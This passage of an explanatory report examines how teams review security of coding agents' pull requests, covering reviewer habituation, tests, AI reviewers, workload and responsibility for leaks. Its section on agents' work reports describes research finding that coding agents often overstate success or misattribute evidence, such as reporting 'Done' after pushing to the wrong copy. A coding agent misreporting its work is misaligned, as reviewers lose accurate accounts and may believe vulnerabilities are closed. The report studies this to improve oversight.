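Reviewers may also have become better at using the agents. Maintainers give Copilot a task by assigning it an issue, a written description of a problem. Over time, they could learn to write clearer issues and keep unsuitable tasks for themselves. If many of their early comments were instructions to the agent, as the findings by Duma and colleagues suggest, they would then need fewer such comments. This would explain why approval rose with each person's experience, and why it rose most clearly for Copilot (by 9.1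 points, 95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The study has no data on how reviewers wrote their requests, so this explanation is a guess.

#### Workload

The median time from opening a pull request to a review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 in the late half. Reviewers may have approved changes to clear a growing backlog, although reviews that came after a longer wait were not clearly more likely to be approvals. The wait also includes nights, meetings and other work, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading. Yu and colleagues infer that people spent less time inspecting code, but they did not measure that time.

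#### Habituation

In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same projects (30.7% of reviews compared with 37.8%). By June, they approved agents' work about ten percentage points more often than people's, and the approval rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%. This drop makes it unlikely that reviewers simply became more lenient toward everyone.

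This could mean that reviewers had become habituated to agents in particular, but it could also mean that their trust was justified. The fall in approvals for human work is harder to explain either way. Perhaps developers had begun to give agents the simple tasks, so the human pull requests were more difficult than before.

People who reviewed code from several agents became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. Reviewers may have carried their habituation from one agent to another, but all three products may also have improved over the same months. The comparison is based on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

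Habituation is a reasonable suspicion, given experiments on how people respond to repeated permission prompts. But those experiments showed people dangerous commands and counted how many they refused, while Yu and colleagues did not know which of the approved changes were flawed. They also included reviews of changes unrelated to security, so the same reviewers may have skimmed documentation changes and read login code as carefully as before.

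### How caution can turn into leniency

A reviewer can start out too harsh and later become too lenient. In the monthly figures from Yu and colleagues, agents' work began with a lower approval rate than people's and ended with a higher one, which fits this pattern. The label experiments fit it too, if the students in the patch experiment had less experience of AI-written code than the Microsoft engineers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers may stop noticing the label in a project where nearly every change carries one.

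Reviewers may base their growing trust in an agent on work unrelated to security. Someone who has approved 40 sound layout changes has good evidence that the agent handles layout well, but almost none that it handles password-reset tokens safely. If the reviewer comes to trust it with both, that trust may be justified for most of the agent's pull requests but misplaced for the few that matter most to security.

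To tell justified trust from inattention, researchers would need to know how many flaws the reviewers missed. They could have security specialists examine a random sample of early and late approvals without telling them which were which. If the specialists found no larger a share of flawed changes in the late approvals, the extra approvals would be easier to defend. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and re-checking long runs of approvals, which could supply part of this evidence. A random sample would still be better, because a reviewer can miss a serious flaw without a long run of approvals.

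A more direct test would be to plant known flaws in some changes and track the share that reviewers catch. If the flaws stayed equally hard to find, better agents could not explain a drop in that share. The team would have to tell reviewers about the exercise in advance and block those changes from merging. Reviewers might then pay more attention than usual, so the results would probably overstate how many flaws they normally catch.

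Recording how long reviewers spend on each part of a change would also help distinguish calibrated trust from habituation. Reviewers with calibrated trust might spend less time on page layouts but not on code that handles tokens, whereas habituated reviewers would be more likely to spend less time on both.

A small team would struggle to collect enough results for security alone. If it planted one flaw a month and its reviewers caught five of six in the first half of the year and three of six in the second, the difference could easily be due to chance. Several teams could pool their results, but they would need to plant similar flaws and record how many agent-written changes each reviewer had already seen.

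## Relying on tests, agents' reports and AI reviewers

Few teams have time to read every line their agents write. Instead, reviewers look at test results, scanner warnings, the agent's report on its work and, increasingly, another AI system's review of the change. People are often overconfident in code that has passed its checks, so teams need to know what each check can establish about security.

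### Tests and static analysis

Automatic checks were routine long before coding agents. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how projects began to require passing builds and tests before a person reviewed a change, so that reviewers could concentrate on matters such as design. These projects still assumed that someone would read the code after the checks passed.

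A passing test shows that the code gave the expected result for one input under one set of conditions. This can be good evidence about security if the test tries an attack, such as using a password-reset link twice. But that test doesn't show what happens if two requests with the same link arrive at the same moment. Both might go through before the code cancels the link's token.

Tests are weaker evidence when the agent that wrote the code also wrote them. Suppose the developer asks for links that expire after an hour, and the agent takes this to mean an hour after the customer first opens the link, rather than after the shop sends it. The agent writes code that starts the hour at the first click, and a test that opens a link, moves the clock forward 61 minutes and confirms that the link no longer works. The test passes, but an unopened link in an old email would still work a year later.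 The test compares the code with the agent's understanding of the request, so more tests based on the same understanding would pass too.

A developer can avoid this by writing the most important security tests before the agent starts. The developer can also have a different agent write tests from the requirements without seeing the code, although both agents could misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way.

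Static analysis doesn't depend on the author's understanding of the code, but it finds only the patterns someone programmed it to find. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, point out that such tools miss flaws in who is allowed to do what, or in how services interact. A clean scan of the invoice download is no evidence that customers can open only their own invoices, unless someone has given the scanner a rule about who owns an invoice.

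### What agents report about their own work

An agent usually finishes by summarizing what it changed and checked. This report may be the main account of the work for a developer who was doing something else in the meantime. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) examines how often such reports are wrong. It compares each of 435 reports from SWE-chat, the collection of logged sessions from public projects, with the record of what the agent had done.

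The researchers called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record could support. The lack of a test alone did not make a claim unfaithful, and a claim could be unfaithful even if the agent did not intend to deceive anyone. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The true share could be higher, because they could not settle some claims from the records. But one report can contain many claims, so most of the agents' claims may still have been accurate.

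To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place," although part of the page still had the old controls |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "All clean," based on a line that said only that a tool had checked 236 files |
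| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | Blaming one audio component for a silence that could have had other causes |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy," based on a check of the previous version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two kinds. The researchers divided the four kinds into eleven subtypes. The most common was claiming that work was complete when a required part was missing (32.4%), followed by claiming that the code handled a situation it did not (20.9%). In another 16.5%, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole feature worked. All these claims came from errors that users had noticed, so mistakes that are harder to notice may be more common than the table shows.

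Many false reports came with real work and passing tests. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had pushed the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request didn't include it. If the change had been a security fix, the team could have believed a vulnerability was closed when it was still open.

A reviewer can treat the agent's report as a list of claims to check. If the agent says that the reset link works only once, the reviewer can ask which test showed this and which version of the code it ran on. A command's output is better evidence than the agent's description of it. In the "All clean" case, the agent had filtered the output down to the line about the 236 files, and a later check found an error.

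Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in an agent's report with the session record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Even a perfect detector would pass an accurate report of insecure code, because it checks only whether the report matches the record.

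### When two checks miss the same flaws

Passing tests, a confident report from the agent and a favorable AI review together give more reason to trust a change if each would catch flaws that the others miss.

Suppose ten vulnerable changes undergo two checks, and each check alone would catch half of them. The first check misses five. If the checks fail independently, the second is as likely to catch a flaw that the first missed as any other flaw, so it catches half of those five on average, and an average of 2.5 vulnerable changes get through. If both checks miss the same flaws, the second catches nothing new and all five get through.

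The second check's overall detection rate can therefore be a poor guide to its value. An AI reviewer might catch seven of the ten changes but only two of the five that the first check missed, leaving three undetected. A specialist who caught only four of the ten would be the better second check if three of those were among the five, because only two would then go undetected.

An agent will often avoid a flaw it recognizes, so the flaws left in its code are more likely to be ones it doesn't recognize. A reviewer based on the same model may not recognize them either. It can still be useful, because an agent focused on making a feature work can overlook something it would notice in a separate review. When Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to improve its own code, it corrected almost all the outdated encryption settings but never noticed the missing random value in the Gmail task.

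### Giving a human reviewer an AI review

An AI review can also affect how a person searches code for issues. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals. The researchers planted 48 issues across 12 small programs and analyzed 72 reviews. In a third of the reviews, the developers worked without AI. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT Plus. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted issue and was falsely presented as AI-generated.

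Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for those without AI, but both groups found a median of 50% of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the additional issues that GPT-4 raised as less serious, with an average severity of 1.6 out of 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. The AI reviews saved no time, even when they listed every planted issue, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

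The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and mostly commented on the parts of the code it had pointed to. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. When working alone, the developers found half of the planted issues. If they had also found half of the issues GPT-4 missed, they would have reached about 71%. That estimate is rough, because it mixes averages with medians and the issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder to find. Still, it suggests that the AI review replaced much of the developers' own search instead of adding to it.

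The study used GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models, with only a one-sentence prompt. Most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, rather than security. The effect on attention is more likely to carry over, because it depends on the person as well as the model. As AI reviewers improve, they miss fewer issues, but people also have more reason to stop looking for the rest. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI review only after they have submitted their own comments.

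### How many flaws AI reviewers catch

Newer models find many more bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), Yang, He and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied work reports, introduced CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contains a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers caught about half of these bugs before the merge. The AI reviewer is given the project as it was at the time and isn't told that there is a bug. It succeeds if a panel of three models judges that the bug is among its first five findings.

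The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs for about $3 per pull request. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is a strong result, although most of the bugs were not vulnerabilities.

The gap between those two rates suggests that people and AI reviewers tend to miss some of the same bugs. If people missed 50 of 100 bugs, Opus 5 would miss about 18 of those 50, compared with about 14 if its misses were unrelated to theirs. Together, people and Opus 5 would catch about 82 of the 100 bugs instead of 86. The researchers collected the two groups of bugs in different ways, which may explain some of the gap. The combined figure also assumes that people would search just as hard after reading an AI review, which the experiment with GPT-4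 makes doubtful.

Bug detection by AI reviewers fell by up to 25.5% on code from two large private projects, where bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. Overall, the leading models opened the faulty file in about 96% of their reviews but identified the bug in only 56%. They mostly read and searched the code, and ran it in only 8% of their steps.

The AI reviewers sometimes accepted the author's written claims about the code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both said it worked as intended. An agent's false report could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way, especially if the agent copies the report into the description.

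Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri of Airbnb tested AI reviewers on security. Their evaluation, published in November 2026, used vulnerabilities that outside researchers, hired testers or Airbnb's own engineers had found in the company's live systems. In one test, the AI reviewed 40 pull requests that had each introduced a vulnerability. In the other, it searched existing code that still contained one of 49 known vulnerabilities.

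| Model | Found in the pull request | Found in existing code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

These rates are imprecise because there were so few vulnerabilities. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 on pull requests runs from 37.5% to 67.1%. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each finding matched the known vulnerability, which may have favored its own reviews. But all these vulnerabilities had reached live systems, so a reviewer that catches even half of them could be well worth running.

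An AI review with no findings is weak evidence that a change is safe. When the models missed the vulnerability in a pull request, they usually reported nothing, in 74% of cases for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet and 90% for Opus. Opus returned empty reviews for 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files. These were mostly small changes, such as a new setting or a one-line edit. The models were instructed to miss a theoretical problem rather than raise a false alarm, which may partly explain the empty reviews.

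Neither evaluation measured false alarms. A finding that matches no known flaw may be wrong, or it may be a real flaw that nobody had reported. Opus 5 made about six findings per pull request in CRBugBench, and the benchmark does not measure how many of those that matched no known flaw were worth a developer's time.

Other evidence suggests that sorting through an AI reviewer's findings can be a lot of work. In June 2026, the security company Trail of Bits and OpenAI began using AI to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week, but warns that maintainers must separate real vulnerabilities from plausible false positives. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes security engineers reviewing the findings to reduce that burden. A team without such help could record how many of its AI reviewer's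 findings are real, to see whether the reviewer is worth the interruptions.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI has helped find serious flaws that people had missed for years. On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for critical vulnerabilities in the language itself. Researchers at the security company Wiz had reported them after an AI-assisted search. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role.

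*PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), the Wiz researchers' own report, explains the flaws. When a request ended abruptly, for example because it ran out of memory, PHP could leave corrupted data behind, and a later request could reuse it. An attacker without an account could exploit this to read passwords from the server's memory or run their own code, even if the website's code was secure.

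The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. Exploiting them required combining several flaws and adapting the attack to each server's memory, which Wiz describes as close to the limit of what human researchers could do. With AI, Wiz's researchers built working attacks on several popular website systems in hours.

This is good evidence that an AI-assisted audit can find what years of human review have missed. It is weaker evidence about automatic reviews of pull requests, because specialists directed this work and tested the results. A successful attack also proves that a flaw is real, which a review comment does not. And we can't tell from one discovery how many other flaws the same models missed.

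Attackers can use these models too. Forlini reports that news of the flaws leaked before the fixes were officially released, and that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, then saw early attacks. A team that rejects AI review because of the false alarms may leave some vulnerabilities for attackers to find with AI.

### Choosing a reviewer that differs from the author

The easiest way to get a different AI reviewer is to use a model from another company, which sometimes helps. At Airbnb, GPT-5.5 read three files that loaded data in a well-known unsafe way and reported nothing, while Sonnet reliably caught the problem. In other code, Sonnet described a missing permission check as an unusual coding style, while GPT-5.5 flagged that it let anyone trigger a privileged operation.

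But different models also miss many of the same things. All three models consistently missed flaws in business rules, known vulnerabilities in outside packages, the exposure of data fields meant only for internal use, and attacks that pass through a long chain of services. Mixing models brought no extra benefit when Yang and colleagues combined three reviews into one in CRBugBench. Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its detection rate from 57% to 61%, while reviews by three different models reached 60%.

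A reviewer with different information or a different method may add more than another similar reviewer. A package scanner can look up known vulnerabilities that a model can't infer from the code. A colleague who knows the product can tell which invoice details customers must not see. Running an attack against a test copy of the application gives evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the code.

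For the password reset, the developer could write the tests for expiry and single use before the agent starts. A scanner could then check the packages, and a different model could try to take over a test account. Finally, a colleague who knows the login system could read the code that handles tokens. A second person helps because the developer may overlook the same problems as the agent. If the developer never thought about customers who are already logged in, neither the request nor the developer's own review is likely to cover them.

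Reviewers should also form their own view before they see anyone else's. The AI reviewer could start with the original request and requirements, then read the author's description. Claude Code's auto mode similarly hides the agent's explanations from the model that checks its commands. The human reviewer could write down findings before opening the AI review. None of these studies tested whether either step catches more vulnerabilities, but both take little effort to try.

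A team can also measure how much its checks overlap by collecting pull requests that introduced confirmed vulnerabilities, as Airbnb did, then running each check on them and recording which ones it misses. The most useful second check is the one that catches the most of what the first one missed. A small company may have only ten such pull requests, which is too few for a reliable detection rate but enough to notice, for example, that both of its AI reviewers miss vulnerabilities in one-line changes to settings.

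## Dividing review work across a team

Every check that involves reading code takes a person's time, and agents increase the number of changes but not the number of reviewers. An agent may save the developer of the password reset a day's work, but a colleague still has to understand the result.

### How many minutes each change gets

Suppose five developers at the web shop each spend six hours a week reviewing code, for a total of 1,800 minutes. Before they use agents, they open 60 pull requests a week, so each one gets 30 minutes. If agents raise the number to 240 and the reviewing hours stay the same, each pull request gets 7.5 minutes.

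Suppose one in ten pull requests is security-relevant, and the team reserves a quarter of its reviewing time (450 minutes) for those.

| Pull requests per week | Minutes each, nothing reserved | Security-relevant, a quarter reserved | All others, a quarter reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| 120 | 15 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 240 | 7.5 | 18.8 | 6.3 |

At every volume, the reserve increases the review time for each security-relevant change to two and a half times what it would otherwise be and reduces the time for each other change by a sixth. The time per change still falls as the volume rises. To keep 30 minutes for each security-relevant change at 240 pull requests, the team would have to reserve 40% of its review time, leaving five minutes for each other change. At 480, it would have to reserve 80%, leaving 50 seconds for each other change.

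The reserve helps only if someone recognizes which changes are security-relevant. If nobody realizes that the invoice download could expose other files, reviewers spend about six minutes on it, as they would on a change to a button.

### What has happened to reviewers' workload

Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub in June 2026, according to company figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). The paper also cites Faros AI, a developer analytics company, which used data on 22,000 developers to compare each organization's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the high-use periods, median time in review was more than five times as long, and pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Other changes in those organizations could explain part of the difference, and time in review includes waiting.

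Public projects seem to have moved toward more review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. They see a conflict with the rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found, but both findings could be true if more changes get a review and reviewers approve them more readily.

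Someone else may still need to review an agent's pull request after the developer who started the agent has reviewed it. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, and the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets independent review more often than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author.

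In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 78% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers recruited by email and LinkedIn, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer.

### Why reviewing agents' work can be tiring

Agarwal and colleagues looked for explanations in what practitioners write online. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label a sample of 3,100, and built a theory from the results largely by hand. The theory has 67 proposed cause-and-effect links, none of which the researchers have tested. Some of the documents promote products, and others may be AI-written.

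One proposed cause is that the developer who submits an agent's code may be unable to explain it, which leaves the reviewer "reconstructing intent," as one practitioner put it. For example, if the password-reset code keeps used tokens in the database for a day instead of deleting them, the reviewer has to work out whether the delay has a purpose before judging the code.

Another is lower motivation. Many developers prefer writing code to reviewing it, and some say long sessions with agents' code are draining. The theory predicts that people who spend more of their week reviewing will become less willing to do it well and will therefore read less closely.

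The web shop could use the time agents save on writing code to spend more hours reviewing the extra pull requests. If the theory is right, though, reviewers find fewer flaws in the sixth hour of a day than in the first, so doubling the hours would not double what they catch. Nobody has measured how large this effect is for agents' code.

### Fairness between submitters and reviewers

Code review depends on authors preparing changes carefully and reviewers giving them careful attention in return. Rahman and colleagues asked how it felt to review code that someone had put a lot of effort into, compared with code produced by a prompt. Of 128 usable answers, 57% described giving more time or explanation to people who had visibly made an effort, and 43% described strain or frustration at work that the submitter had passed on to the reviewer. One respondent found it unfair "if it saves the author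 ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour."

Review can also become less personal. In 45% of the answers, reviewers described their work on prompt-produced code as more like an audit than working with its author. Some had stopped writing long explanations for changes that looked like unedited AI output. A junior developer who submits such changes may therefore get less teaching, even if they would have welcomed it. Only 17% of the answers argued for the same standard however the code was produced. The question was optional, so these percentages reflect only the people who chose to answer it.

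The survey also measured how likely people were to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For refactoring, 52% were likely to accept a human's change and 20% an AI's. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8% and 5%, so almost everyone wanted an explanation regardless of who wrote the change. The question about AI changes always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation, which may have widened the gaps.

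Submitters can remove much of the unfairness by doing some of the reviewer's work in advance. When asked what makes a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible, 82% of respondents gave great weight to a professional response to the first feedback and 81% to evidence of testing, but only 23% to an active GitHub profile. For the password reset, the developer could list the requirements, point out the lines they had checked themselves and identify any they did not understand.

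### Low-effort pull requests

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examines cases where the exchange broke down. "Slop" is a common insult for low-quality AI output. The researchers searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests whose titles or labels contained terms such as "slop" and "ai spam," removed false matches by hand, and were left with 1,786 pull requests in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 335 in July 2026.

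Maintainers merged only 11 of the pull requests. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours, and the typical one changed just 37 lines. About a third did not address any issue listed in the project, and contributors disclosed AI use from the start in 14%.

These figures measure how often maintainers use the label, which is partly a matter of opinion. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 pull requests, and for another 117 their only reason was that the change looked AI-generated. Two projects supplied 42% of the sample. The word also became more popular over this period, which could account for some of the growth. But many projects may close such pull requests without labeling them, so the true number is probably higher.

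A quick rejection limits the time a maintainer spends, but someone who made an honest mistake learns little from it. General suspicion may also hurt genuine newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Inside a company, a reviewer can't easily close a colleague's work without comment, so a low-effort pull request may take more of the reviewer's time than in a public project.

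### The flood of vulnerability reports at curl

Vulnerability reports create a similar imbalance, because AI makes them easy to write, but somebody still has to check each one. The curl project, whose free tool for transferring data over the internet has many billions of installations, began paying for such reports through the platform HackerOne in April 2019. During 2025, the project received a growing number of reports of flaws that did not exist, including some that cited functions that were not in the code.

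LWN reports that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried several remedies. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could create new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that payments would stop on January 31, 2026.

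Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had almost disappeared by spring. Ending the payments may have discouraged people who hoped for easy money, but AI models also improved, and curl's experience can't separate the two effects. The total number of reports kept growing. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg put the rate at more than one a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. By late October, curl was temporarily receiving about ten a day, and every report in the previous few months had involved AI.

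#### Better reports, more work

Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), explain why better reports did not reduce the work. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but a technically accurate one can take hours or days to assess. The hard part is usually deciding whether a real bug gives an attacker anything useful.

Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in early November, at the project's request. The maintainers confirmed five (11%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that three were not bugs. The remaining report was backward, and its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

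Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of reports from earlier in the year. The curl project had begun to set a higher bar for calling something a vulnerability, which may explain part of the difference. If each report took two hours to assess, the batch would have taken 90 hours, or 18 hours for each confirmed vulnerability. The maintainers also got 36 real bugs to fix, though most were problems that no user had ever run into.

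#### Sharing the work with outsiders

On October 26, curl began handling reports of low and medium severity in public, so that anyone could help assess the reports and fix the flaws. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes the maintainers as overloaded and says that over 90% of reports in recent years fell below high severity. Handling these reports in public gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Stenberg considered this acceptable for minor flaws and kept the serious ones private.

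More volunteers came forward, although the number of new contributors was already growing and many were using AI. The change also moved some of the work to review. In *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg mentions spending more time than usual on contributors' pull requests. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, reports that another 25 findings from Anthropic were waiting until after the next release. Nobody has measured whether the maintainers now work fewer hours.

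A company can't usually publish its unfixed vulnerabilities, but it can divide the work in a similar way. Any developer who knows the product could assess minor reports, leaving the security specialists free for serious ones. This is safer if people tend to overstate severity, as Stenberg has found with curl's reporters.

### Ways to protect reviewers' time

Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents, many of them from companies selling tools, about how to change or replace pull requests. None of the measurements in these documents tested whether a remedy improves review. A team therefore has to choose a remedy based on indirect evidence and the problem it has. Sending changes to particular reviewers only divides the web shop's 1,800 minutes among them. To give the average change more time, the team must also open fewer pull requests, make them quicker to review or spend more hours on review.

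#### Limits on number and size

The most common response among projects in Treude and Baltes's review was to restrict who can submit changes, or how many. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for. In October, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* explains. A similar limit would suit a company team too, because developers who reach it must help get existing changes through review before adding more.

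Size limits address the problem of reviewers putting off very large pull requests. Half of the respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues postponed or skipped very large AI-written pull requests that the submitter had not split up. But the pull requests that maintainers called slop were mostly small, so a size limit would have stopped few of them. Splitting a change can also hide a flaw. If one pull request creates password-reset tokens and another checks them, each reviewer may assume that the other pull request handles expiry. One person should review both, or at least test the finished feature.

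#### Evidence from the submitter

Of 171 survey respondents who proposed a team rule for AI-written pull requests, 33% wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a trial run for a database update. For the invoice download, the developer could supply a test in which one customer tries to download another customer's invoice and the server rejects the request.

Reviewers need evidence they can run, because agents' reports on their own work are often partly wrong. curl's question about AI use failed because nobody could check the answers. Stenberg welcomes the working demonstrations that now come with many AI-written reports, because they help prove the problem exists.

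#### Predicting which changes will be costly

Reviewers could use a model to predict which pull requests will take the most time. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained one on 33,707 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset, using information available at submission, such as the number of changed lines and file types. They counted a pull request as high-effort if it was in the top fifth by number of reviews and comments.

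Given one high-effort and one ordinary pull request, the model ranked the high-effort one higher about 96% of the time, but only 83% of the time in projects it had not seen before. When it flagged a fifth of all pull requests, it caught 69% of the high-effort ones, while random flagging would catch 20%.

Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, had less success with the same dataset. Their models explained only 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% in time to merge. They tried to predict exact amounts, which is harder than picking out the top fifth, and they included pull requests by humans. They recommend treating such predictions as advice rather than as decisions about a change.

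Neither model predicts security risk. A one-line change that makes the password reset's random generator insecure might get no comments, so a model would probably rate it as easy to review. Past reviewers also did not comment on vulnerabilities they missed, so a model that learns from their comments will treat similar changes as easy. Dao and colleagues suggest letting simple fixes through quickly, but a team should first check whether a fix touches anything security-relevant.

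#### Routing by risk and named owners

Fourteen of the documents in Treude and Baltes's review described giving riskier changes more review. In the theory by Agarwal and colleagues, practitioners expect this to be faster than applying strict rules to everything, but this is their opinion. In the survey, 15% of the proposals involved sending certain changes to a responsible person, such as having an expert review any AI-written change to logins, permissions or secrets.

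The simplest way to divide review work is to name owners for particular folders, so that any change to the login folder goes to someone who knows it. This would catch the change to the random generator but could miss the invoice download, which might sit in a folder for customer pages. The team could also ask every submitter whether the change opens files, runs commands or shows one customer's data, and send it to an owner if it does.

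Owners can easily become a bottleneck. Of the web shop's 240 pull requests a week, 24 are security-relevant, and reviewing them at 30 minutes each takes 12 hours. A single owner with six hours a week for review could give each only 15 minutes, and nobody would cover when that person was on holiday.

#### Rotating reviewers

Yu and colleagues suggested rotating reviewers to reduce habituation, but they did not test it. Rotation also spreads tedious work more fairly. Its main drawback is that reviewers find unfamiliar code hard to understand, so a rota that includes everyone could send a change in the login code to someone who has never seen that code.

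The web shop could rotate security reviews only among people who know the code. If four of its five developers learn the login and payment systems, two of them can spend their reviewing hours on security-relevant changes one week and the other two the next. Each of these changes gets its 30 minutes, and nobody has to review only sensitive code every week. The other three developers still have 216 pull requests to review in 18 hours, or five minutes for each, so the team also needs to limit how many it opens.

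## Deciding who answers for a vulnerability

Some flaws will get through however a team divides its reviewing. Suppose the web shop's developer asks an agent to make sure customers can download only their own invoices. The agent's code compares the invoice's owner with a customer number sent by the browser instead of with the logged-in account. An ordinary browser sends the right number, so the tests pass, but anyone who edits the request can pose as another customer.

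The developer submits the change. A colleague approves it after six minutes, and an AI reviewer also approves it. Three months later, an attacker downloads 20,000 invoices with customers' names, addresses and purchases.

### Four questions about one leak

When people ask who is responsible for the leak, they may want to know who caused it, who must fix it, who deserves blame or who is legally liable. These questions can have different answers.

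The leak happened because the agent wrote the faulty comparison, the developer submitted it, the colleague approved it and an attacker exploited it. Listing these causes helps the team prevent the next leak by showing where someone could have stopped this one, but it doesn't show who deserves blame.

The repair should go to whoever can do it fastest, even if that person never saw the change. Someone has to correct the check, search the logs for other downloads and prepare a notice to customers. If the team argues about fault before assigning the repair, the invoices stay exposed longer.

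Blame depends on what people knew or should have known, and on what they could have done. An experienced developer who skipped an obvious test deserves more blame than an unsupervised junior, even if both submitted the same code. Legal liability depends on statutes and contracts, so the company may have to pay compensation even if none of its staff deserves much blame.

### Whether anyone can fairly be blamed

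The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some machines cause harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could predict and control its behavior. When a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, and the machine can't bear responsibility itself.

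This describes part of the invoice case, because nobody at the shop or the agent's maker could have predicted that exact comparison. But the faulty code had no effect until people released it, and they could read and test it first. Matthias's argument applies better to an agent that acts directly on a live system, for example by deleting a database before anyone can review the action.

Even then, one can reply that the developer remains responsible, because they chose to rely on an agent knowing that agents sometimes get access checks wrong. They didn't need to predict this particular mistake. Deborah Johnson made a related argument in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on what people decide about who must answer for a technology, rather than on the technology alone.

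The reply is weaker when the developer had little choice. If a manager required everyone to use agents and set a deadline that left no time for testing, the manager did much of the delegating.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the opposite danger, that a person with little control over a system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the organizations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public attention focused on the operators' mistakes, although poor information and automation had contributed.

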